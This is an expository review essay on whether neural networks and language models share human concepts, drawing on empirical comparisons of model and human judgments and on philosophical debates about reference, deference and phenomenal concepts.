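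One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program made altered copies of the networks that drew them. Over many generations, one line of networks came to draw a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a randomly initialized network with the same architecture in the usual way to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

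The two networks have little resemblance internally. The network from Picbreeder represents the skull as symmetrical from an early layer, and has separate units for features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and the earlier layers contain a patchwork of irregular shapes. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can make the skull wink or open its mouth, but doing so in the trained network just distorts the picture.

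Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because separate parts do the work of one, and *entangled*, because features that should be independent affect each other. They attribute its difference from the Picbreeder network to the order of learning. The Picbreeder network's ancestors produced symmetrical images long before they produced anything like a skull, and later generations inherited the symmetry.

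The experiment does not refute the contravariance principle. Drawing one picture is an easy task for a network with spare capacity, so we should expect many solutions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on a huge number of skulls might learn that skulls are symmetrical, but they did not test this.

Their claim that language models are fractured too is a hypothesis. In one of their examples, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but said that three chickens, two ducks and four geese made ten. This looks like a failure of the generality constraint, since anyone with the concept of addition should be able to apply it to geese as easily as to erasers. GPT-4 got such sums right, but it could have had either a single way of adding or separate ways that all worked.

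Kumar and colleagues also cite Nikankin and colleagues' finding that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". But the later work by Feucht and colleagues suggests that such a network may be less fractured than it looks.

### What would convergence show about concepts?

These studies suggest that architecture matters less than the general argument assumes. Text models with somewhat different architectures can have representations similar enough for one to be translated into another, while two networks with the same architecture can produce the same image of a skull in very different ways. In most of Koepke and colleagues' tests, the vision model is a transformer, like the language models, though its detailed structure differs from theirs. What a network learns from, and in what order, seems to matter at least as much as how it is built. This weakens but doesn't refute the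 premise that different architectures mean different processing profiles, because networks with similar representations can still differ in their speed, errors and processing steps.

Even complete convergence would not settle whether the networks had the same concepts. If sharing a concept requires referring to the same things, we would still need to know what each representation refers to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of alignment can't solve the *disjunction problem*, a long-standing puzzle about what determines the content of a representation. Suppose that a state becomes active for dogs and also for foxes at dusk. It might represent dogs, and be mistaken about the foxes, or it might represent anything that is either a dog or a fox at dusk. Two networks could both have this state, at the same distances from their other states, and we would still have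 no reason to prefer either answer.

If two networks must give a concept the same inferential role to share it, convergence is more informative, but only when researchers also test how the networks use their representations. Stitching tests this, as does recovering text from translated embeddings. If they must represent the concept in the same format, matching distances between representations would be enough on some interpretations of "same format", but not on Barsalou's. For example, a text model might place *red* between *orange* and *purple*, as a vision model does, without being able to re-create the sight of anything red.

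The remaining differences do not show that the networks have different concepts either. A photographer may think of cars as similar if they look good from the same angle, and a mechanic may think of them as similar if they have the same engine. They organize their knowledge of cars differently, so their conceptions differ, but each knows what the other means by "car".

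## Where do the representations of AI systems match human concepts, and where do they differ?

Neural networks could agree with one another and still categorize things in ways that no person would. Researchers test for this by giving people and AI systems the same task and comparing their answers. Newer models have replaced most of those tested so far, so the results are a better guide to what kinds of differences exist than to how large they are now.

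### Choosing the odd one out

The largest comparisons use a task in which a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object changes what the other two seem to have in common. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if the third object is wine, which is more like milk.

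In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) used 1,854 everyday objects about which 12,340 people had already made 4.7 million such choices. They collected the same number of choices from each of two models. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs, as people had. ChatGPT-3.5 could not process images, so it received each object's name and a short definition.

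Du and colleagues then worked out which properties best explained the choices. Suppose a strawberry scores 2 for food and 1 for redness, a banana scores 2 and 0, and a fire engine scores 0 and 2. To find how similar two objects are, we multiply their scores on each property and add up the results. This gives 4 for the strawberry and banana, 2 for the strawberry and fire engine, and 0 for the banana and fire engine, so the fire engine is the odd one out. The researchers' program worked in reverse, starting with the choices and finding the scores that best predicted them, with no information about the properties. People then named the properties, or *dimensions*, by looking at the objects with the highest scores on each one.

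The researchers kept 66 dimensions for people and 66 for each model. By a lenient standard (a correlation above 0.2), 38 dimensions were common to people and both models. When each model was compared with people separately by a stricter standard (above 0.4), 42 of Gemini's dimensions and 31 of ChatGPT's matched a human one. Dimensions for animals, food and technology appeared in all three sets. Only people had dimensions for white, red and black, while the models had some narrower ones, such as vegetables, livestock and headwear.

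ChatGPT's missing colours have a simpler explanation than the embodied argument. It was given definitions of the objects, and a definition of a mug doesn't mention the colour of the mug in the photograph. Du and colleagues found that language models agreed with people more when given descriptions of the particular images. This can't explain why Gemini, which saw the photographs, had no dimension for red either. But a system can have a concept without using it in this task. People have the concept *vegetable*, yet their choices revealed no separate dimension for it, probably because they treated vegetables simply as food.

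A model trained only on text can also learn representations that match human concepts fairly well. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used such representations to predict people's choices about pictures. People agreed with one another enough that more accurate predictions were possible.

### The same choice for different reasons

Networks that learn only to classify images represent them more by appearance and less by meaning than people do. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied VGG-16, an older network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They calculated 20 million odd-one-out choices from its activity, extracted 70 dimensions from them, and compared these with 68 dimensions from human choices. Raters who did not know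 where each dimension came from judged whether it concerned appearance, such as being round or green, or meaning, such as being food. Most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, while most of the network's concerned appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks had a similar visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text.

Both studies used the same human data, so we can combine their results. People relied on appearance more than ChatGPT did and less than VGG-16 did. The differences therefore seem to depend heavily on what a system learned from, rather than reflecting a single difference between brains and machines.

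The similarities that people and the neural network VGG-16 assigned to pairs of objects had a correlation of 0.55. Even dimensions that matched well differed on closer inspection. The network's "animal" dimension gave low scores to some animals and high scores to cages and mesh, perhaps because animals in photographs are often behind them. Mahner and colleagues also removed dimensions one at a time to see which mattered most for each of 10 million choices. In many cases, people and the network chose the same object, but different dimensions mattered most to the choice.

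### Ratings of sensation and movement

If concepts depend on the body, the gap between people and models should be largest for features closely tied to sensing and moving. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 4,400 English words that people had rated in two earlier studies, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Some questions covered general features, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine what it refers to. Others asked how much people experience a thing through each of six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, or through movements of five parts of the body. People rated *flower*, for example, on both smell and movements of the torso.

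Xu and colleagues asked the same questions of GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained on text, and of GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images. They checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. The table shows how often they found no evidence that a model fell short of this standard.

| Features rated | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
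|---|---|---|
| **General** | 16 of 28 comparisons | 7 of 7 |
| **Senses** | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| **Movement** | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The embodied argument predicts this pattern. DeepSeek-V3, a later model, did about as well as GPT-4. Xu and colleagues point out, however, that writers describe movement less often than other features, so text gives a model less information about it. The two explanations are hard to separate, because people have little reason to write down what everyone with a body already knows.

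GPT-4's successes are hard to reconcile with the embodied explanation. GPT-4 has no hands, yet it agreed with individual people about touch and about hand and arm movements better than they agreed with one another, and it met the same standard for taste. Of the six senses, it did worst on hearing. A shortage of text doesn't obviously explain that either, since people write a good deal about sounds. The standard is fairly lenient, though, because a model that gives roughly the average answer will agree with most individuals better than two people with unusual opinions agree with each other.

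The questions also test a narrower claim than a modal theory such as Barsalou's makes. When Xu and colleagues asked the models how much they experienced things through the senses, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much *human beings* experience them. Someone who had never smelled anything could answer that correctly about flowers. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can re-create a smell, though a low score does show that it knows too little about human experience, which is a gap in its conception of flowers.

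### Typical and untypical birds

Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models represent such differences. They compared the representations of more than 40 models with ratings from three classic 1970s studies, in which people rated how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories.

The models separated the categories reasonably well. Shani and colleagues clustered each model's vectors for the items and measured how well the clusters matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average score across models, using each model's best layer, was about 0.55.

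The match within categories was much weaker. If a model represents typicality as people do, its vector for *bird* should be closer to its vector for *robin* than to its vector for *penguin*. The correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT, an older model that learns by filling in missing words. It was below 0.15 for most models that learn by predicting the next word, as chatbots do. Most of the models seem to fall well short, even allowing for variation in people's ratings, because Shani and colleagues used average ratings, which are usually easier to predict than one person's.

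This method may underestimate what a model can do when asked a question. Du and colleagues found that the similarity judgments of Qwen2-VL, a model that takes in images, had a correlation of 0.70 with people's when they asked it to choose the odd one out, but only 0.42 when they calculated the similarities from its internal activity. For Llama 3.1, the two figures were almost the same, 0.51 and 0.49. Shani and colleagues could not test closed models such as GPT-5 because their method needs access to a model's vectors.

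Their other main finding is that language models compress categories more than people do. A good set of categories has to be simple but also keep similar things together. Shani and colleagues measure both and add them up:

score = complexity + spread

complexity = log₂ *N* − (1/*N*) × Σ *n* log₂ *n*

Here *N* is the number of items and *n* is the number in each group. Eight items in two groups of four have a complexity of 3 − 2 = 1, and the same items in four groups of two have a complexity of 3 − 1 = 2. The spread is the average squared distance of the items from the centre of their group. Having fewer groups reduces the complexity but usually increases the spread, so a low score means a good compromise between the two.

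The clusters from the models had lower scores than human categories, whatever the number of clusters. Shani and colleagues conclude that the models favour efficient compression, whereas people keep detail that may help them reason flexibly. But the comparison is biased towards the models. Human categories have no positions in a space, so we can measure their spread only with a model's vectors. The clustering method looks for groups with a small spread in that same space, so categories that people developed for other purposes would be unlikely to do better. The finding about typicality is therefore stronger evidence of a difference than the finding about compression.

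### What comes to mind

Recent models still differ from people in what they mention about a concept when they aren't told which features to consider. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list properties of abstract concepts. Someone asked about freedom, for example, might mention a feeling of relief, an open road or the right to vote. Earlier studies had found that people's lists for abstract words include many sensations, emotions and social situations. The new study tested 21 models, including leading ones, and found a large and consistent gap between their answers and people's. Other studies it cites found that language models can approximate people's ratings of emotion, sensation and movement when asked about those features directly.

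The models probably have more of the relevant information than their lists suggest. The researchers searched inside Google's Gemma models with a tool that separates a network's activity into simpler features, and found features related to sensation and movement, internal states and social life. So a model may be able to use this information when a question calls for it, but not bring it up by default.

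Machery would call this a difference in concepts, because he identifies a concept with default information, but on the definition used here it is a difference in conception. The difference also complicates the prediction that gaps should be largest where the body matters most. Xu and colleagues found no general tendency for models to match people better on abstract words than on concrete ones, even though an abstract concept like freedom has no shape or smell. Barsalou could reply that abstract concepts draw on emotions and other internal states, which models may also lack. But if both concrete and abstract concepts depend on the body, it is harder to say where the embodied argument predicts a small gap.

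The same model's concepts can appear more or less similar to people's depending on the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) measured the similarity between concepts using lists of features, choices among three items and direct ratings of pairs. People's answers agreed well across the three tasks, but the language models' answers did not. Similarities based on a model's choices accounted for 82% of the variation in those based on people's feature lists, but only 69% of the variation in those based on their ratings. Researchers who use a single task may therefore overestimate or underestimate how much a model's concepts resemble people's.

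### What brings models closer to people

In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that the architecture and size of vision models made little difference to how well they matched human similarity judgments. The training data and the task the models learned mattered much more. This is some evidence against the view that architecture determines which concepts a system has, since changing the architecture should then change how closely a model matches people. The models matched people well on some concepts, such as food and animals, but not on others, such as those connected with royalty or sport.

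For language models, the evidence is less clear. Shani and colleagues found that BERT, with 340 million adjustable weights, matched human categories at least as well as models a hundred times larger. They infer that architecture matters more than size. But BERT was also trained on a different task, and two much simpler methods of turning words into vectors did about as well as large modern models, so training may matter more.

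Adding images to the training data seems to bring models closer to people on visual features, as we would expect. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compared model and human ratings of how much things are experienced by sight, and reported a correlation of 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. The later, published version of the study found that GPT-4 improved most on features that people associate with sight. This association accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with only 26% for Gemini and PaLM. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also differ in ways that OpenAI has not disclosed, so images may not be responsible for all of the improvement.

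Researchers can also train a model directly on human judgments. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) first adjusted one vision model to predict people's odd-one-out choices about the same 1,854 objects. They then used it to label many new sets of three photographs and trained other vision models to reproduce those labels.

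To test these models, the researchers collected new judgments from 473 people. The table shows how often the models chose the same object as most people. Guessing would match the majority 33% of the time. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Judgment | Models before training | Models after training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Comparing very different things** | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
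| **Comparing things in one category** | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| **Finding the item from another category** | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The biggest improvement was in comparisons between very different things. People see that dogs and fish are both animals although they look different, but the original models often grouped things by appearance instead. One of them represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After training, it represented lizards as similar to other animals. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better original vision models, or slightly better, but much worse than the trained ones.

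The models also improved at tasks other than judging similarity, which suggests that they had learned more than how to imitate similarity judgments. In 32 of 40 tests, they became better at recognizing kinds of thing from one example of each. They also became less certain about the comparisons that took people longest. For comparisons between very different things, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from below 0.2 to about 0.5.

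These models became more like people without a change of architecture, which is evidence against the premise that a different architecture always means a different processing profile. The evidence isn't conclusive, because two systems can find the same comparisons hard for different reasons. But the first step, adjusting one model to predict human choices, needed only a linear map, which reweights and mixes features the network already has. Part of the original gap therefore came from how much weight the network gave each feature, as with the photographer and the mechanic who group cars differently.

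*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses dimensions derived from human behaviour to align language models that take in images, and tests the models both when they answer immediately and when they reason step by step.

### Concepts that people do not have

The comparisons so far have started from human concepts and looked for them in machines, but a network might also have concepts that no person has. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) argues that networks probably learn both kinds. In his view, having a concept means being able to tell fairly well what it applies to and to do certain tasks with it. He leaves out the ability to combine concepts, so his standard is easier to meet than Shea's.

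Freiesleben's evidence for human concepts in neural networks comes partly from experiments in which researchers find a direction in a network's activity that separates, for example, pictures containing red from pictures without it. Moving the activity in that direction makes some networks more likely to classify a picture as a fire engine, so these networks seem to use redness to recognize fire engines. However, if the only orange objects in the pictures are basketballs, a direction found this way might stand for either orange or basketballs.

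His evidence for nonhuman concepts comes from *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. In a famous case, adding noise too faint for people to notice made a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Some of the patterns that networks respond to also hold beyond the training data. The fine texture of knitted wool, for instance, may be a reliable sign of a sweater even if people hardly use it. But a network that recognizes sweaters by their texture may just apply the ordinary concept *sweater* in an unusual way. To show that it has a nonhuman concept, researchers would have to find that it represents something people do not already think about.

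Which concepts count as human can also change over time. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. *Smartphone* was not a human concept a hundred years ago, but children now learn it. A concept that only a machine has today could become human if someone learned it from the machine.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that human players may lack in AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that can be passed on to another player or program to help it solve a task. They searched AlphaZero's network for vectors linked to its plans, and kept those that contained information found in its own games but not in human ones. They also kept only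 concepts that another AI system could learn and use.

The researchers then turned the concepts into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters, including former world champions. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the side of the board where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters chose the same moves as AlphaZero more often than before. Their comments also suggested that they understood the plans behind the moves.

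With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from practice. The grandmasters might also have learned which moves AlphaZero tends to choose without learning the concept behind them. Many of the plans combined familiar ideas in ways that break the usual rules of good play, so the players may have learned new uses for old concepts. Even so, the players were learning from a program with a very different architecture and no body. If they can now recognize the same opportunities as AlphaZero and draw the same conclusions from them, they share much of the concept's inferential role with it, though they probably don't represent the concept as a vector.

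The study is weaker evidence about machine concepts in general, because Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another system could learn. Some of the concepts they discarded may be useful to AlphaZero but impossible to teach to a person. Those would better support the view that differently built minds have different concepts, but a person who couldn't learn them would also find it hard to say what they were.

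## Can an AI system acquire human concepts through language?

Chess grandmasters have learned from AlphaZero by studying its moves, but people usually pass on concepts in words. A patient who reads "urticaria" in her doctor's letter can wonder whether she has urticaria before she knows what it is. If she can acquire a concept just by learning a word, perhaps a chatbot can too, even if it processes the word very differently.

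### Elms and arthritis

The philosopher Hilary Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech. But if he had pointed to an elm and said "This is a beech", he would have been wrong, so his word "beech" must have referred to beeches. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give two reasons why it did. English speakers have long used the word for beeches, and people who know little about trees defer to experts, using "beech" for whatever trees the experts call beeches.

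*Social externalism* is the view that what a person's concept refers to depends partly on how other people use the corresponding word. It explains why Burge's patient, who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, is wrong about arthritis. Someone might object that he has a concept of his own, *tharthritis*, which covers a disease of joints and thighs, and that his belief about tharthritis is true. Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, restates Burge's replies. The man and his doctor can agree that he has arthritis in his ankles, which is hard to explain if he has no concept of arthritis. And when the doctor tells him that arthritis can't occur in the thigh, he accepts that he was mistaken rather than complaining that she is quibbling about words.

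If this is right, two people can share a concept with very different processing profiles for it, and the first premise of the general argument is false for many concepts. Processing still matters a little, because a person defers to better-informed people only if she is disposed to change how she uses a concept when they correct her. But this disposition is a small part of a processing profile, and a machine might have it.

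### Butlin's medical chatbot

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that a chatbot could share human concepts in this way, but that a language model such as GPT-3 could not. His argument has five steps:

1. A system represents rashes only if some part of it has the function of carrying information about rashes.
2. The functions of the parts depend on the function of the whole system.
3. To have the *concept* of a rash, the system must also be able to recombine its representations, as the generality constraint requires.
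4. A chatbot whose function is to diagnose illness could meet both conditions.
5. If it also relies on human usage of the word "rash", its concept refers to the same thing as people's concept.

Butlin's chatbot asks people about their symptoms and recommends what to do. It can do this well only if it keeps track of facts about the user, such as that she has a red patch on her calf. It would also benefit from recombining what it represents, since the same symptom, such as swelling, can occur on an ankle or an abdomen. It might guess that a rash is shingles and choose questions to test the guess.

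To defer, the chatbot would have to adjust how it uses words to match people who know better. If it calls a felt-tip pen mark a tattoo and the user corrects it, it should stop using the word for such marks. Butlin also considers theories that don't depend on deference to experts. On one of them, people can use each other as instruments. Someone who can't recognize a curlew's call can keep track of curlews through a friend who can, and a chatbot could keep track of headaches through users who say they have them.

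The chatbot could therefore have the concept *headache* without ever having had a headache. Unlike Burge's patient, who has felt arthritis but knows little about it, the chatbot would know what the textbooks say about headaches. Butlin thinks its lack of experience would make its conception of headaches very unusual, but that it could still understand people who talk about them. He gives embodied theorists the example of an athlete born without legs, who can understand a sentence about a footballer kicking the winning penalty.

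Two thinkers can refer to the same thing and still misunderstand each other, as the patient and her doctor did over urticaria. Butlin thinks a shared word usually prevents this, because a listener normally takes a familiar word at face value without having to work out what it refers to.

According to Butlin, GPT-3 fails at the first step. Its developers trained it only to continue text, so it needed to represent the word "rash" but not rashes. It answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, but Butlin thinks it could do that by representing which sentences are common. Someone could ask GPT-3 about a rash, but that wouldn't make representing rashes its function. Similarly, hammering is not a shoe's function even if a camper uses the shoe to hammer in a tent peg, because hammering played no part in how the shoe got its shape.

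### Models trained to do more than predict text

Butlin's two kinds of system have since merged, because developers now also train language models to complete tasks. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that this further training can give a model's internal states functions that concern the world.

They require that a state carry information about something, as smoke does about fire, and that evolution, learning or training favoured the state because it carries that information. Neurons that detect edges meet both conditions. Evolution favoured them for detecting edges, so it is an error when they fire and no edge is there. Smoke without fire is not an error in this sense, because none of these processes favoured smoke for carrying information about fire.

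Text carries information about rashes because people who had seen rashes wrote it. If developers reward a chatbot for accurate answers about rashes, training favours internal states that help the chatbot get the facts right, and those states acquire the function of tracking rashes. They keep that function even when the chatbot answers wrongly.

How far this argument applies depends on what the training rewards. People who can't tell whether an answer is true may reward it for sounding right, and the model's states may then have the function of tracking what people *believe* about rashes. Training on computer programs is less prone to this problem, because a program that looks right may still fail to run. By Butlin's criterion, a current model may have concepts in some areas and not in others. Coelho Mollo and Millière also limit their claim to areas where the training emphasized accuracy.

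They argue more tentatively that predicting text is sometimes enough by itself. Researchers trained a network, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move from lists of moves in the board game Othello. It developed internal states that represented which squares were empty and which player held the others. When researchers changed the state for one square, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. If training on text can produce similar representations in other narrow areas, even GPT-3 may have represented more than words.

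A model also has to recombine its representations, and researchers disagree about how well current models do this. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one representation for sums, tables and academic references, which is some evidence that it can. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) finds several similarities between human concepts and features inside Claude. One feature responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes, in words or pictures. By contrast, *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that the features researchers find in language models fall far short of human concepts, which form hierarchies and combine in new ways. It therefore recommends that developers design models to have concepts rather than look for them afterwards.

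### The octopus on the cable

Other critics doubt that text can provide meaning at all. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts replying in one person's place. It can manage small talk. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it can't help. Bender and Koller conclude that a system can't learn meaning from linguistic form alone.

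The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy make the related criticism that language models don't represent words in a way that supports the ways people use them. People use what they know about words to describe what they see, to form an accurate picture of what someone tells them, and to get what they want. The criticism was a serious one for models that only continued text, but many current models describe photographs and choose their words to achieve a goal.

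The bear example is also out of date, since a current chatbot can suggest what to do with the sticks. Bender and Koller could answer that the chatbot's training text contains plenty of advice about bears. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that language models learn patterns in what people say about the world, not in the world itself.

In their reply to the sceptics, Mandelkern and Linzen address a slightly different question from Bender and Koller's. They ask whether a system's words refer to anything, whatever it has learned about them, rather than whether it could learn from text what words refer to. Their example is Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not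 something true about Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not be saying anything about anyone.

On this account, Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. A language model trained on the same sentence got the word from the same people, so its word may refer to Peano too. By the same reasoning, the octopus's word "bear" might refer to bears, even though the octopus's conception of them is useless in an emergency.

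Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber where his only contact with the outside is a text screen. He gradually learns to use it and writes "Get me out of here!" Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to accept that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber. The example is good evidence that someone could refer to things without perceiving them. But Izzy has a human brain, and people may judge that he means something by his words partly because they assume he thinks as they do.

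Another reply is that meaning doesn't always require reference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill's view that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which a system can learn from text. People also have concepts of things they can't perceive, such as justice and prime numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that many different networks of concepts could each be consistent, so something else has to connect a network to the actual world. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

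### Deferring without intentions

Deference may require more than learning a word from other people. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. To keep referring to him, a speaker has to intend to use the name as others do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that language models have no such intentions, so their words don't refer to anything.

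One argument begins with ambiguous words. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in the window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would say that she was wrong because she was talking about the animal, even though her sentence is true if "bat" means a cricket bat. A language model that produced the same sentence without any intention would not be talking about either kind of bat.

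Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that such an intention need not be conscious or easy to put into words. It could just be the fact that one of Sita's two concepts, and not the other, led her to speak. They deny that a language model has anything similar, partly because it starts with the same vector for "bat" whatever the word means. This is a weak reason because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière explain, language models learn to represent words differently in different contexts. A model can have one representation for the bat in a cave and another for the bat in a cricketer's hand.

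Hattiangadi and Schoubye's stronger argument is a thought experiment. Suppose a community uses the same words as English speakers, in the same patterns, but means completely different things by them. A model trained on that community's text would have the same weights as a model trained on English. They conclude that language models are sensitive to statistical patterns and not to what people mean. An externalist can accept this and still say that the two models' words refer to different things, just as the words of two internally identical people can if the people live in different surroundings.

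The argument therefore challenges the idea that models *grasp* meanings more than the idea that their words have them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that people can learn from a chatbot even if its words mean nothing. A user who asks whether any mammals can fly, and gets an answer containing the word "bats", will naturally take it to be about the animal and may learn something true.

Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models can have the modest kind of intention that deference requires, but warn against expecting more of a model than of a child. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls for experiments on whether models can meet Putnam's and Kripke's conditions. A good first experiment would be Butlin's test of whether a system changes its usage when someone corrects it. After being corrected, a chatbot may stop calling pen marks tattoos for the rest of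 a conversation but do it again in the next one. A person who did that would seem either to have forgotten the correction or not to have deferred.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, think that philosophers have made reference depend too much on how humans achieve it. They imagine a bank whose AI system, SmartCredit, gives a customer called Lucie a score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her credit. The bank can show her the calculations, but these don't settle the question, because the same program with different training data might have predicted her politics or her favourite films. On Cappelen and Dever's theory, what the score refers to depends on the system's causal history. An AI system can refer to whatever was the main source of the relevant information in its training, whether or not it intends to.

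Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model trained on text about many people called Muhammad might refer to a famous boxer every time it used the name, even when telling another Muhammad his credit score. They also point out that most effects don't represent their causes. Coelho Mollo and Millière's second condition addresses this latter point by counting only states that training has favoured for the information they carry. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of connection to the world matters, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

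People could also defer to AI systems. *Technohybridism* (2026) argues that if meaning depends partly on how a community uses its words, a technology that takes part in that use can change what the words mean. People might then share a concept with AI systems partly because they have adopted the systems' usage.

### Pain and other sensations

Words for sensations may be an exception to all this. Many philosophers believe in *phenomenal concepts*, which a person can normally have only if she has had the relevant experience. David Hume similarly wrote that a blind man can form no notion of colours. If the concept *pain* is like this, a chatbot that has never felt pain can use the word fluently and still lack the concept.

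The usual example is Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Defenders of phenomenal concepts say that she gains a new concept of red that she could not have had in the room.

Ball thinks Mary had the concept all along. After leaving, Mary could truthfully say that she used to wonder what it was like to see red but now knows. That makes little sense if her old question and her new knowledge involve different concepts. And if the concept were new, she would gain a vast number of new beliefs, including that what it is like to see red is not a number, but that would hardly surprise her.

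Ball also argues that people rely on each other for concepts of sensation. Many people believe that nausea is a kind of pain. Many of them would accept correction, as Burge's patient did, so it is natural to say that they have the ordinary concept of pain but are wrong about what it covers. Someone who had never felt pain could defer to other people in the same way. Ball holds that these arguments make phenomenal concepts implausible, but admits that they do not show the idea is incoherent.

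A defender could reply that until Mary sees something red, she only borrows the concept of red from other people. Ball responds that Mary could also acquire the concept from her own scientific theories, with no community to borrow it from. There is still a real difference between borrowing a concept and having it independently. Many people borrow the concept *elm*, but very few borrow *pain*, so a chatbot that did would be unlike almost everyone it talked to.

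Even if phenomenal concepts exist, Butlin thinks a chatbot could have the concept of red that Mary has in her room, and that this would be enough to understand the sentence "rashes are typically red". He points to Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy but learned English and became an author. But Keller could feel an itch or a burn, which must have helped her understand other people's sensations. A system without any sensations would lack that help. *The Grounding Gap* found that larger models were no better than smaller ones at mentioning internal states as often as people do, so more training on text may not make up for this lack.

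The answer also depends on why experience is supposed to matter. Gilbert Harman held that a blind person lacks the full concept of red because she can't form thoughts about red as a direct result of seeing it. A machine with a camera might meet this functional requirement. A philosopher who thinks the concept requires conscious experience of red would need to know whether the machine has that experience.

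### What a chatbot's reports about itself could mean

Suppose a chatbot writes that it is in pain. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the sentence has no meaning of its own, so it is neither true nor false. If Ball's argument extends to machines, the chatbot may be using the ordinary concept of pain, and its statement could be true or false, like a person's. But having the concept wouldn't be evidence that it feels pain, since someone who has never felt pain can also have the concept. On the phenomenal view, a chatbot that has never felt pain can't say, in the full sense, either that it is in pain or that it is not.

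A model's report can reflect its internal state without being true. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers increased the activity of a feature in Claude that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude then described its own physical form as the bridge. The words plausibly still referred to the bridge, which is why the description was false. An unusually active feature for pain might likewise make a model say it was in pain, whether or not it felt anything.

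### Models with eyes, ears and hands

Many AI systems now take in images and sound, and some, such as Google's Gemini Robotics models, control robots. The argument that AI systems lack human concepts because they have no bodies therefore no longer applies to all of them.

However, a body may not make the difference that embodied theorists expect. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device called a *sensorigraph*, which records everything that millions of people see, hear and do. A network trained to predict these recordings would connect words with sights, sounds and movements in great detail. But it would learn only from recordings, just as a language model learns only from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore conclude that sensory data alone do not connect a system's representations to the world.

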